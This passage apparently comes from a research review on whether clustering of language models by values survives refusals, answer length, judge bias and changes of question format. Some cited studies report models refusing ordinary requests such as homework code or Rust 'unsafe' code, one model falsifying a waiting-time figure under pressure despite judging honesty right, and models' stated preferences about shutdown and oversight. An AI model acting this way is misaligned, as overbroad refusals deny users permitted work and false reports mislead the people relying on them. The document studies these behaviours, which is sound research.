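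4 × (share missing for liberals + share missing for conservatives),

which here is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Filling every gap with a neutral 3 gives 0.58, close to the original figure.

| Model | Gap among the answers given | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.679 | 0.676 to 0.682 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.121 | 0.769 to 1.427 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.615 | −0.045 to 1.146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.468 | −0.199 to 1.108 |

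Scoring Claude Haiku 5.5's refusals as neutral gives a gap of 0.551, and comparing only the questions it answered for both the liberal and the conservative version of the same user gives 0.579. These estimates are close, but the worst-case range includes zero, so the answers alone are not enough to establish that the model adapts to its users at all, or whether it adapts more or less than GPT-6 Luna. Llama 4 Scout adapts more than GPT-6 Luna in this sample however refusals are scored, because its lowest possible gap is above GPT-6 Luna's highest.

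The bounds don't show which values inside the range are likely. Claude Haiku 5.5 would reach −0.045 only if every answer it refused to give would have taken the most extreme position against the user's side, which is hard to believe. The bounds also don't account for sampling error, and they depend on the assumption that the model would have given an answer each time if it had not refused.

When a system refuses most of the time, the bounds rule out few or no possible slopes. Timoneda estimated how far each system's position on abortion moved, on a scale from 0 to 10, with each of the four steps from a strongly conservative to a strongly liberal user. The fitted slope can only lie between −3 and 3. Gemma 4 refused every time, so its bounds are −3 and 3. The bounds are −2.55 and 2.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 92% of the time, and 0.32 and 1.08 for GPT-5.5.

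The same method works for distances between models. In the ten-question example, the true distance could be anywhere from 0 to 16 between A and B, and from 4 to 20 between B and D, so we can't tell which pair is closer. If B and D had refused only four questions and contradicted each other on the other six, A and B could be at most 8 apart, and B and D at least 12. B would then be closer to A than to D whatever the missing answers were. Researchers could mark the joins in a dendrogram that stay the same for every possible set of missing answers.

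### Disagreement over whether and how to refuse

When models write free text, refusals can be scored like any other answer, so they don't show up as missing data. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* examines this on a large scale. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They added versions in which the user clearly favours one side. In one request, the user wants an exciting story about teenage shoplifters without any moral lesson, which sets creativity against moral instruction.

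Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible strategies for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched every reply to a point on the scale. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger as the measure of disagreement. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them. The requests were designed to divide models, so ordinary conversations would produce less disagreement.

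A refusal to write the shoplifting story can count as strong support for moral instruction, so refusals add to the measured disagreement. If nine models comply and score 5 while three refuse and score 1, the standard deviation is 1.73, above the researchers' threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Three refusals can be enough to make a scenario look like a major conflict of values.

Refusals differed widely in the high-disagreement scenarios. OpenAI's o3 gave flat refusals much more often than the other models. Claude models tended to explain themselves or suggest an alternative, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests. OpenAI's models refused more flatly on chemical risks, and Claude 4 Opus did so on biological ones. Refusal is therefore an important part of the disagreement, but these figures do not measure how much of the disagreement it caused.

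Models can also disagree over how to refuse. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The scenario counted as one of high disagreement, but a researcher who recorded only whether each model refused would have found no disagreement.

The study's outliers show that models can be far from the average for opposite reasons. The researchers called a reply an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Grok 4's outliers tended to come from doing things other models would not, such as telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tended to come from refusing ordinary requests, such as writing code for a simple homework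 problem, that other models accepted. A tree based only on each model's distance from the average would place the two side by side.

### When a refusal expresses a value

Some refusals reflect a model's values. Three Claude models declined to write a letter to a grieving user in the voice of the user's dead father, on the grounds that it might blur important boundaries. They offered sympathy in their own voice instead. The choice was between comfort and something else the models give weight to, so a researcher who deletes these refusals loses information about the models' values. Someone who thinks developers' choices separate the models could also point to refusal policy as one of the plainest of those choices.

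Timoneda's control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza, supports the idea that refusals can be a policy rather than an inability. All six systems took sides and moved toward the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 refused this question 1% of the time, compared with 92% for abortion. But the same refusal policy can reflect different values in different models. One developer may want its model to leave political judgments to the user, while another may want to avoid quotations that embarrass the company.

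It is more useful to distinguish principled refusals, which depend on what is at stake in a request, from broad filters, which react to its topic or wording. Researchers can look for a filter by making harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the study of model specifications, some models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of the programming language Rust. The larger models refused while the "mini" versions complied, so the refusals are unlikely to reflect a better grasp of the danger. Claude 4 Opus also refused to draw up a study plan for synthetic biology. The researchers attribute the differences between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics mainly to a separate classifier that screens Opus's conversations. A refusal caused by that classifier is stronger evidence about the service than about the model's values.

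Researchers can also test whether a model's refusals depend on who is asking. If a model stays out of the abortion debate on principle, it should do so for everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its replies to all others. On political questions in general, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservatives most often and users described as politically neutral least often. Neither model appears to apply a rule evenly, though there might be a reason to treat some users differently, such as to correct an apparent mistake.

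Another check is to compare a model's answers to the test question with its earlier replies. Gemma 4 was more neutral on the test question than on abortion in general. It refused to take a position whenever the question came up, but its earlier replies to strongly liberal users leaned toward legal abortion, averaging 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0 on the first three statements.

A principle should also hold up under some pressure to abandon it. Jalal-Kamali gave six models 100 requests for help with something mildly questionable, first in plain form and then with an instruction to keep ethical considerations out of the reply. In the plain form, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the premise of 77 requests, DeepSeek-R1 57, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 and Qwen3.7-Max 25. With the instruction, Gemini rejected one, and Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen rejected none. GPT-5 still rejected 16 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 8. Opus did the task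 while openly objecting to the instruction in 17 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 5.

Llama objected to the plain requests more often than any other model, but never objected when a user asked it not to. A value profile based on the plain requests would make Llama look highly principled, while one based on the requests with that instruction would group it with the models that never object. The judges agreed poorly about the plain requests, so the exact figures for those are uncertain, but they agreed well on which models resisted the instruction.

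Researchers have good reason to keep a refusal in a model's value profile if the model refuses a harmful request but not a similar harmless one, treats different users alike, and keeps refusing under pressure. None of these tests is decisive on its own. If the model fails them, researchers should record the refusal separately.

### Longer answers mention more values

Answer length can change the groups even when no model refuses. If a judge records which values appear in free text, a longer answer will usually score on more of them. Suppose three models can mention any of ten values. Model S gives a short answer that mentions the first three on the list. Model L has the same priorities but writes more and mentions the first seven. Model T mentions the first two and the eighth. S and L differ on four values, while S and T differ on only two, so S is grouped with T even though S and L have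 the same priorities.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured how strong this effect is in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026). They asked eight models about 28 contested topics, such as capital punishment and homeschooling, with either no length limit or limits of 50 to 1,000 words. A judge checked each reply against a list of arguments that a professional debater had written for both sides. Without a limit, the average reply ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3.

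Longer replies covered more arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 31% of the listed arguments in replies of up to 100 words and 57% in replies of 700 to 1,000 words. Models differed much less when the researchers compared replies of similar length. In replies of 300 to 500 words, for example, coverage ranged from 41.5% to 49.5%. With a limit of 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 8.7 percentage points more than Grok 4 but wrote three times as much. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan attribute the gap mainly to length.

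Under limits of 50 to 200 words, all eight models gave priority to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, although Grok 4's economic lean was small enough to be doubtful. Matching for length therefore removes much of the difference in how many arguments the models mention, but they still tend to choose the same kinds. Differences in verbosity cannot explain this shared tendency, which is some evidence for common values, or at least for common emphasis.

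Another way to control length is to fix the number of arguments. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) asks models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflect their most important values. A value's score is the position of the first argument that expresses it, divided by the number of arguments. A verbose model can't gain an advantage by adding arguments, but scores are comparable only between answers with the same number of arguments, because a value that first appears in the third argument scores 0.6 in a list of five and 0.15 in a list of twenty.

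A judge can also misread what a model leaves out. Jalal-Kamali asked six models to reveal the reasoning behind their answers. GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests, while the other five models never did so in 500 requests combined. As a result, judges found ethical considerations in only one of GPT-5's replies, compared with at least 95 from each of the other models. A tree built from those labels would separate GPT-5 from the rest because it withheld its reasoning, regardless of its values.

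### Judges and their taste for length

A judge model may score a longer answer higher even if it contains nothing new. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates this bias from recognition of quality with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, one answer is a padded version of the other, so a judge that scores on quality should call a tie or prefer the original. In the second, one answer is a complete reply and the other is the same reply cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. Three judge models could recognize quality, choosing the complete reply in 88% to 100% of the second kind of pair, but they were also biased toward length, leaning toward the padded answer in the first kind.

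Other judges do not reward length alone. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an automated marking system gave higher scores only for new content, not for padding, and lower scores when the answer was repeated. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 gave lower marks to wordier replies to customer complaints. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction for length bias and have to measure it for the judge they use.

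*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) uses simulated data to demonstrate a suitable check for length bias in a judge's scores. The check subtracts the human raters' average score from the judge's score and tests whether the difference grows with answer length. People may have good reason to rate longer answers higher, so the judge counts as biased only if its scores rise more with length than theirs do. In the simulation, length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the judge's.

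Researchers can then subtract the effect. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusts the score S of a reply of length L by

adjusted score = max(0, S − β(L − L₀)),

where β is the rise in score per extra character and L₀ is a reference length, the median for replies to the same type of question. With β = 0.0001 and L₀ = 1,151, a reply of 2,151 characters and a score of 0.60 falls to 0.50, and one of 651 characters with the same score rises to 0.65.

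Neither end of a value scale is better, and longer answers may raise a model's score on fairness but lower it on decisiveness, so β has to be estimated separately for each value. Like residualizing on capability, the length correction can also remove real differences in values. If a model's answers are long because they treat every side fairly, its score will lose part of that trait. Asking every model for the same length avoids the regression, but models don't follow length limits equally well. With a limit of 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 190 words and Grok 4 averaged 107.

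Hedged answers also leave more to the judge's interpretation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had three judge models decide whether each free-text answer was for, against or neutral. Pairs of judges chose the same category 70% to 78% of the time for seven open-weight models, but 40% to 58% of the time for three closed models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The team also had people rate a sample of the open models' answers, and one rater agreed less with the others, apparently because that person marked hedged replies as neutral. If hedging also explains the judges' disagreement, a cautious model's place in a tree will depend on which judge is used. Researchers can at least report whether the same clusters appear with each judge.

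### Stricter and looser versions of one model

Safety-tuning intensity is often a common cause of refusals, hedging and warnings. In the ten-question example, A and B could be two versions of one model, with the same values but stricter safety training for B. Suppose a second model, C, answers all ten questions and contradicts A on each, and D is likewise the strict version of C. The table shows the distances.

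| Pair | What the two have in common | Refusals as neutral | Refusals as missing, per shared question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Base model and values | 8 | 0 |
| C and D | Base model and values | 8 | 0 |
| B and D | Strictness | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | Looseness | 20 | 2 |

Scoring refusals as neutral makes the two strict versions join first, so the tree doesn't show which base model each came from. If refusals are treated as missing instead, each strict version joins the looser version of the same base model. To isolate the effect of strictness, researchers need several versions of one base model, trained identically except for the strength of their safety training.

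The variants that Wachter and colleagues trained come close to this design, since each family starts from one model. They show that further training can change how often a model takes a position, even when the base model and size stay the same. But the researchers trained the variants to hold particular political views, so avoidance and political lean changed together, and the effect of strictness alone remains unknown.

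The training method matters as well as its strength. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks models' stances through post-training, which usually starts with example answers and then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. It compares three algorithms for the second step. PPO largely preserved the stances the model had learned from the examples, especially with a strong penalty for departing from them. SimPO changed them modestly. DPO amplified the stance expressed in the preferred answers, particularly if the model already leaned that way. Two developers could therefore use similar examples and preferences but produce models that differ in how firmly they take a side.

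If stricter versions of a model refused more questions but answered the rest as before, strictness would be purely a confound, and researchers could remove it by analysing refusals separately. If the other answers changed too, safety training would be altering the values that the profile is supposed to measure, and no method of scoring refusals would separate strictness from values.

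## Do the groups hold across question formats, settings and actions?

Models that share values should still group together when researchers reword the questions, change the setting or observe what the models do, but models that share only an answering habit might not.

The groups can stay the same even when the models' profiles change a lot, as long as the profiles all change in the same way. Won and colleagues report something close to this with an English translation of their 18 dilemmas. The choice probabilities of eight models shifted by about 0.20 on average, and models switched their choices on two to six dilemmas, but the relations between the models stayed intact.

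### Five ways to ask about the same outcomes

Studies of what models prefer have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because each used its own questions. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences using forced choices. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a game in which a model could choose 1, 2 or 3 points, but taking 3 points also brought a penalty, such as the model's own shutdown, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. Of 48 combinations of a model and a type of penalty or reward, only five showed coherent preferences, and 26 showed no trade-off.

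To find out how much the format matters, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and varied only the way of asking. The 15 outcomes all concern an AI's own situation, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. Eight models faced each outcome in five formats, with five repeats:

- a forced choice between two outcomes
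- a points game with the cost given in numbers
- a points game with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a prediction of the model's own next choice

Hung put the scores from each format on a common scale and estimated how much of their variance came from each source. Only five models had complete enough data for this step.

| Source of variation | Share of the total | What it means |
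|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% | All models favour an outcome, whatever the format |
| Format and outcome | 29.7% | A format makes an outcome look better or worse for all models |
| Model and outcome | 2.7% | A model favours an outcome more than other models do, in every format |
| Model, format and outcome | 18.6% | A model favours an outcome more than other models do, but only in some formats |
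| Repeats | 31.1% | A model answers the same question differently each time |

Apart from noise, models can differ from one another only through the two sources that involve the model. Their variances are 0.0279 for the part that holds in every format and 0.1963 for the part that depends on the format, so the format-dependent share is

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

Some format dependence would appear by chance even if the format had no effect. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and stayed below 36.5% in 95% of them. In the real data, the share was still between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung left out any one format, any one model, or the four outcomes that fitted the points game poorly.

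Like Meyer and colleagues' figure for response bias, the 87.6% is a share of the differences between models. After averaging over the formats, the five models' profiles correlated at 0.62 to 0.95, with a mean of 0.77. The models therefore agree substantially about these outcomes, and it is mainly their departures from the consensus that change with the format. But a dendrogram depends on those departures. With five formats and five repeats, the share of a model's distinctive profile that would recur with new formats and repeats is

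0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.35.

With one format and one answer per question, the figure is 0.05. More repetition hardly helps, and adding formats helps more. Ten repeats in five formats would raise the figure to 0.38, while five repeats in ten formats would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

The same calculation for single outcomes gives widely varying results. Only preferences about human oversight scored above 0.80, at 0.89. Accepting criticism (0.77) and the properties of a successor model (0.75) came close. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, Hung found no stable difference between models. Two models might therefore be grouped together by their preferences about oversight even if no grouping based on the full list of outcomes holds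 across question formats.

Results agreed across formats only when the questions were nearly the same. Averaged over models, forced choices correlated at 0.99 with predictions of those choices, and the two points games correlated at 0.86 with each other. But forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the points game that used numbers and at −0.29 with the one that used words. Hung had to write part of the wording for the latter game and cannot fully rule out that its scale is reversed, but the main result does not depend on it.

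The figures also come from five models and one unusual subject, the models' own deletion. Models have little reason to hold settled views on this, and developers may train them to give particular answers about it. Preferences about honesty or fairness could be more stable, but there appears to be no comparable analysis of them.

### The models that dropped out

Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the calls and gave a usable answer to 63.3%. Refusals also varied by format. Across all eight models, the question about exchange rates drew refusals in 8.6% of calls and usable answers in 71.9%, while the game with costs in words drew usable answers in 92.3%. Every exchange rate Claude gave was zero, so there was no difference between outcomes to analyse. Measuring refusal style with one format would give a poor estimate of it for another.

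The variance calculation needs a score in every cell of the table, so Hung dropped Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, although Llama was missing only a few of its 375 scores. The remaining five models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, gave usable answers to at least 98.5% of the calls, so refusals explain almost none of the format dependence among them. It is still unknown whether a model that often refuses would be more or less consistent.

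The sample included both Llama and Hermes to test whether pre-training fixes a model's values. Nous Research built Hermes on the same base weights as Meta's Llama, so the two models differ only in post-training. If pre-training fixed their values, their profiles should be similar, but the profiles correlated at 0.05. Llama's profile correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of the GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, which share none of its weights.

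Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the calls, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that post-training sets the profile. More than half of its answers were malformed, and about a third of its replies ran into the length limit. Its profile correlated at no more than 0.26 with that of any other model, but a profile that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly. Hung accepts that the data cannot show whether Hermes's profile is different or just noisy, and recommends repeating the comparison with a higher length limit.

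### When the task changes

Most robustness checks change a question's wording but not its purpose. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine open-weight models about consumer choices involving flights, restaurants and products, and found that results depended more on the model than on the wording.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They had five models make forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models reasoned within the task before choosing "A" or "B". The 50 outcomes were of the kinds that Mazeika and colleagues listed, including lives saved, sums of money and more computing power for AIs.

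The order of the outcomes stayed broadly the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, though the list includes uncontroversial extremes such as a cure for Alzheimer's and nuclear war. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Disputed questions were affected most. Rankings of human lives in different regions, of animals and of the model's own preservation were among the least stable, while rankings of world events changed least.

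Trade-offs changed more across contexts than ranks did. The researchers treated the ratio of two outcomes' utilities as an exchange rate and compared its largest and smallest values across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this spread must be noise, because the highest of five imprecise estimates always exceeds the lowest, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator is near zero.

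In a separate experiment on attitudes to 15 countries, the team compared the effect of changing the context with the effects of paraphrasing and changing the temperature. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant change, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature changes. The direction of the change was partly the same across models. All five moved toward favouring countries of the Global South when writing a video script, and toward the Global North when given no task. A shared shift does not change the groups, but the models also differed in how much they reacted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its ranking of outcomes significantly in 33% of comparisons and Llama 3.1 8B in 12%, so the distance between those two depends on the task. The difference may be partly statistical, because real shifts are easier to detect in a model that answers consistently.

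Trhlik and colleagues compared the models with one another only in an exploratory writing experiment. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in the five contexts, and the team ranked them by the emotions and personality traits expressed in their texts. Agreement between the five contexts' rankings averaged 0.66 on Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts. The models' order was therefore only moderately stable, although the models typically differed by just 0.3 percentage points. The rankings also reflect emotional tone, which is not a value.

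### Several orderings in one model

Fitted utilities assume that a model has one ordering of the options and departs from it at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. In one of their four tasks, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors around a single ordering occasionally produce such cycles, but the researchers found more and larger violations than any single ordering with independent noise could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed.

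They then fitted a model in which each choice comes from one of several orderings. With probability πₖ the language model uses ordering k, and within that ordering

P(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)),

where θᵢₖ is the score of option i in ordering k and αₖ is the chance of a coin-flip answer. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ordering and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five. Across the four tasks, several orderings usually predicted held-back choices at least as well as one, and often better.

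An average over such orderings can make two models look alike when they are not. Suppose model A splits its answers evenly between the scores (3, −1, 1, −3) and (−1, 3, −3, 1) for four options, and model B splits its answers evenly between (3, −1, −3, 1) and (−1, 3, 1, −3). Both models average (1, 1, −1, −1), so their average profiles correlate at 1, but each of A's orderings correlates at only 0.2 with each of B's. Conversely, two models that share an ordering but use it at very different rates may have averages that hardly resemble each other.

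Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings of whom to sacrifice but differed in some of their orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS had dissimilar overall rankings, although some of their orderings matched. A dendrogram built from averages would misplace both pairs.

A model with several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. It also took more than one ordering to describe how most of the models compared the populations of American cities, a question with a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. The researchers attribute this to persistent confusion about particular cities, and they acknowledge that errors correlated across questions could look like separate orderings.

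### From stated values to choices and actions

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated values with their choices. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, completed a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They also answered 15,000 questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions expressing different values, and a model's profile was how often it picked each value.

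A model's questionnaire profile correlated with the profile of its own choices at only 0.32 on average. The models' choices were almost identical to one another, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Their questionnaire profiles also agreed well, at over 0.85, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 0.70 with the others. Gemini would therefore stand apart in a tree built from the questionnaire but not in one built from the choices.

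The near-perfect agreement probably exaggerates how alike the models are. As in *CCD-Bench*, models can match on ten totals and still disagree about individual cases. Some values may also make for poor advice. An option written to express power or hedonism, for example, may be a bad answer to a worried parent that any sensible adviser would avoid. The average profile of 47 people correlated at 0.99 with that of the models, which fits this explanation. Individual people varied far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that variation is noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions, enough to estimate how often they favoured a value to within 15 percentage points.

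Question formats agree better when they use the same situations. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had open-weight models rate possible responses to 5,144 situations, choose between them, and write their own. Among 17 configurations with complete data, the order of a model's ten values had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. The two free-text correlations are less certain because they depend on the program that identifies values in the replies.

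Models may not act on the option they judge right. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which option was right for a person in a difficult position, and separately put the models in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital employee must report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes, and a figure below 30 would secure a bonus that pays for three jobs. OLMo-3 7B judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios, and did so less often in versions without the pressure.

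Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Ai2's Tulu 3, which share the same base weights, are a more informative pair in the experiment than Llama and Hermes. Llama showed the gap between judgment and action, while Tulu showed none that the test could detect. Two such models could share a cluster when grouped by their moral judgments but not when grouped by their actions. The models reasoned before judging but had to act with a single letter, which weakens the comparison because Llama's actions came closer to its judgments when it reasoned about the stakes first. But format alone cannot explain why pressure widened the gap, because the versions without pressure had the same difference in format.

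Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not see the promise compared texts written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with texts written for one in the bottom third. The texts for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt simply told the model to make an effort, its texts beat those from the same prompt without that instruction 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognize better work.

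The result rules out only one way in which utilities might guide behaviour. Developers train models to do good work whatever the purpose, and the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. They also did not ignore the stakes completely, since texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and their refusals. A model's fitted utilities may thus predict its recommendations better than its effort. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar stated preferences spent free time with tools differently.

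### Whether values may depend on context

A defender of shared values can reply that values can depend on context and still be values. People are blunter with a friend than with a client and more careful with a patient's money than with their own, yet we still say they have values. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, people's questionnaire answers correlated with their own choices at 0.41, only slightly higher than the models' 0.32. If that much inconsistency showed that models have no values, it would show the same about people. Trhlik and colleagues also describe the shifts between contexts as structured rather than random.

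This is a good reply to the claim that models have no values, but it helps less with grouping them, because each model then needs a separate profile for each context, and clusters from one context may not apply in another. The reply also requires ruling out imitation. A model writing a Reddit post may adopt opinions common on Reddit, and that shift would be just as structured as a change in the model's priorities.

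One way to tell the two apart is to check whether there is a reason for the shift. A model that values accuracy might be stricter in a news article than in a casual post. It is less obvious why a model would change the relative worth it gives to lives in two regions when it switches from a school essay to a video script.

### Predicting behaviour in a new format

The closest existing test concerns risk. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave 54 models from six developers risk-taking questionnaires, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and real people's dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. A judge model compared the models' advice on the dilemmas by riskiness. Models with higher questionnaire scores gave riskier advice, but lottery choices did not predict this. The study found a similar pattern in people. Their questionnaire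 answers predicted which advice they preferred, while their lottery choices did not.

A habit of picking high numbers would not make a model's advice bolder, so these questionnaires measure something that carries over to behaviour. The failure of the lotteries shows that a precise, forced choice is not automatically the better measure. Fish and colleagues excluded models that lacked the necessary skills or answered too erratically, but the remaining models could still differ in capability. Post-training that encourages hedging could also lower both a model's questionnaire score and the riskiness of its advice. The experiment covered only one trait, willingness to take risks, and did not test whether whole groups of models reappear.

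To test whether the groups hold, researchers would form them from one format, such as forced choices between outcomes, and use them to predict behaviour in another, such as advice to users or tool use. They would then measure the distance between each pair of models in each format. If the groups hold, pairs that are close in the first format should also be close in the second.

Models of similar capability, or with similar refusal rates, could produce the same match without sharing values. Researchers can check for this by adapting the shuffling test for developers' names. They would swap the models' names in the second set of distances, but only among models with nearly equal capability scores and refusal rates. If the real names still predict behaviour clearly better than the shuffled ones, the models in a group have something else in common that affects what they do.

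This requires a large sample. Three matched pairs of models allow only eight arrangements of the names, so even a perfect match would occur by chance at least one time in eight. Ten pairs allow 1,024 arrangements.
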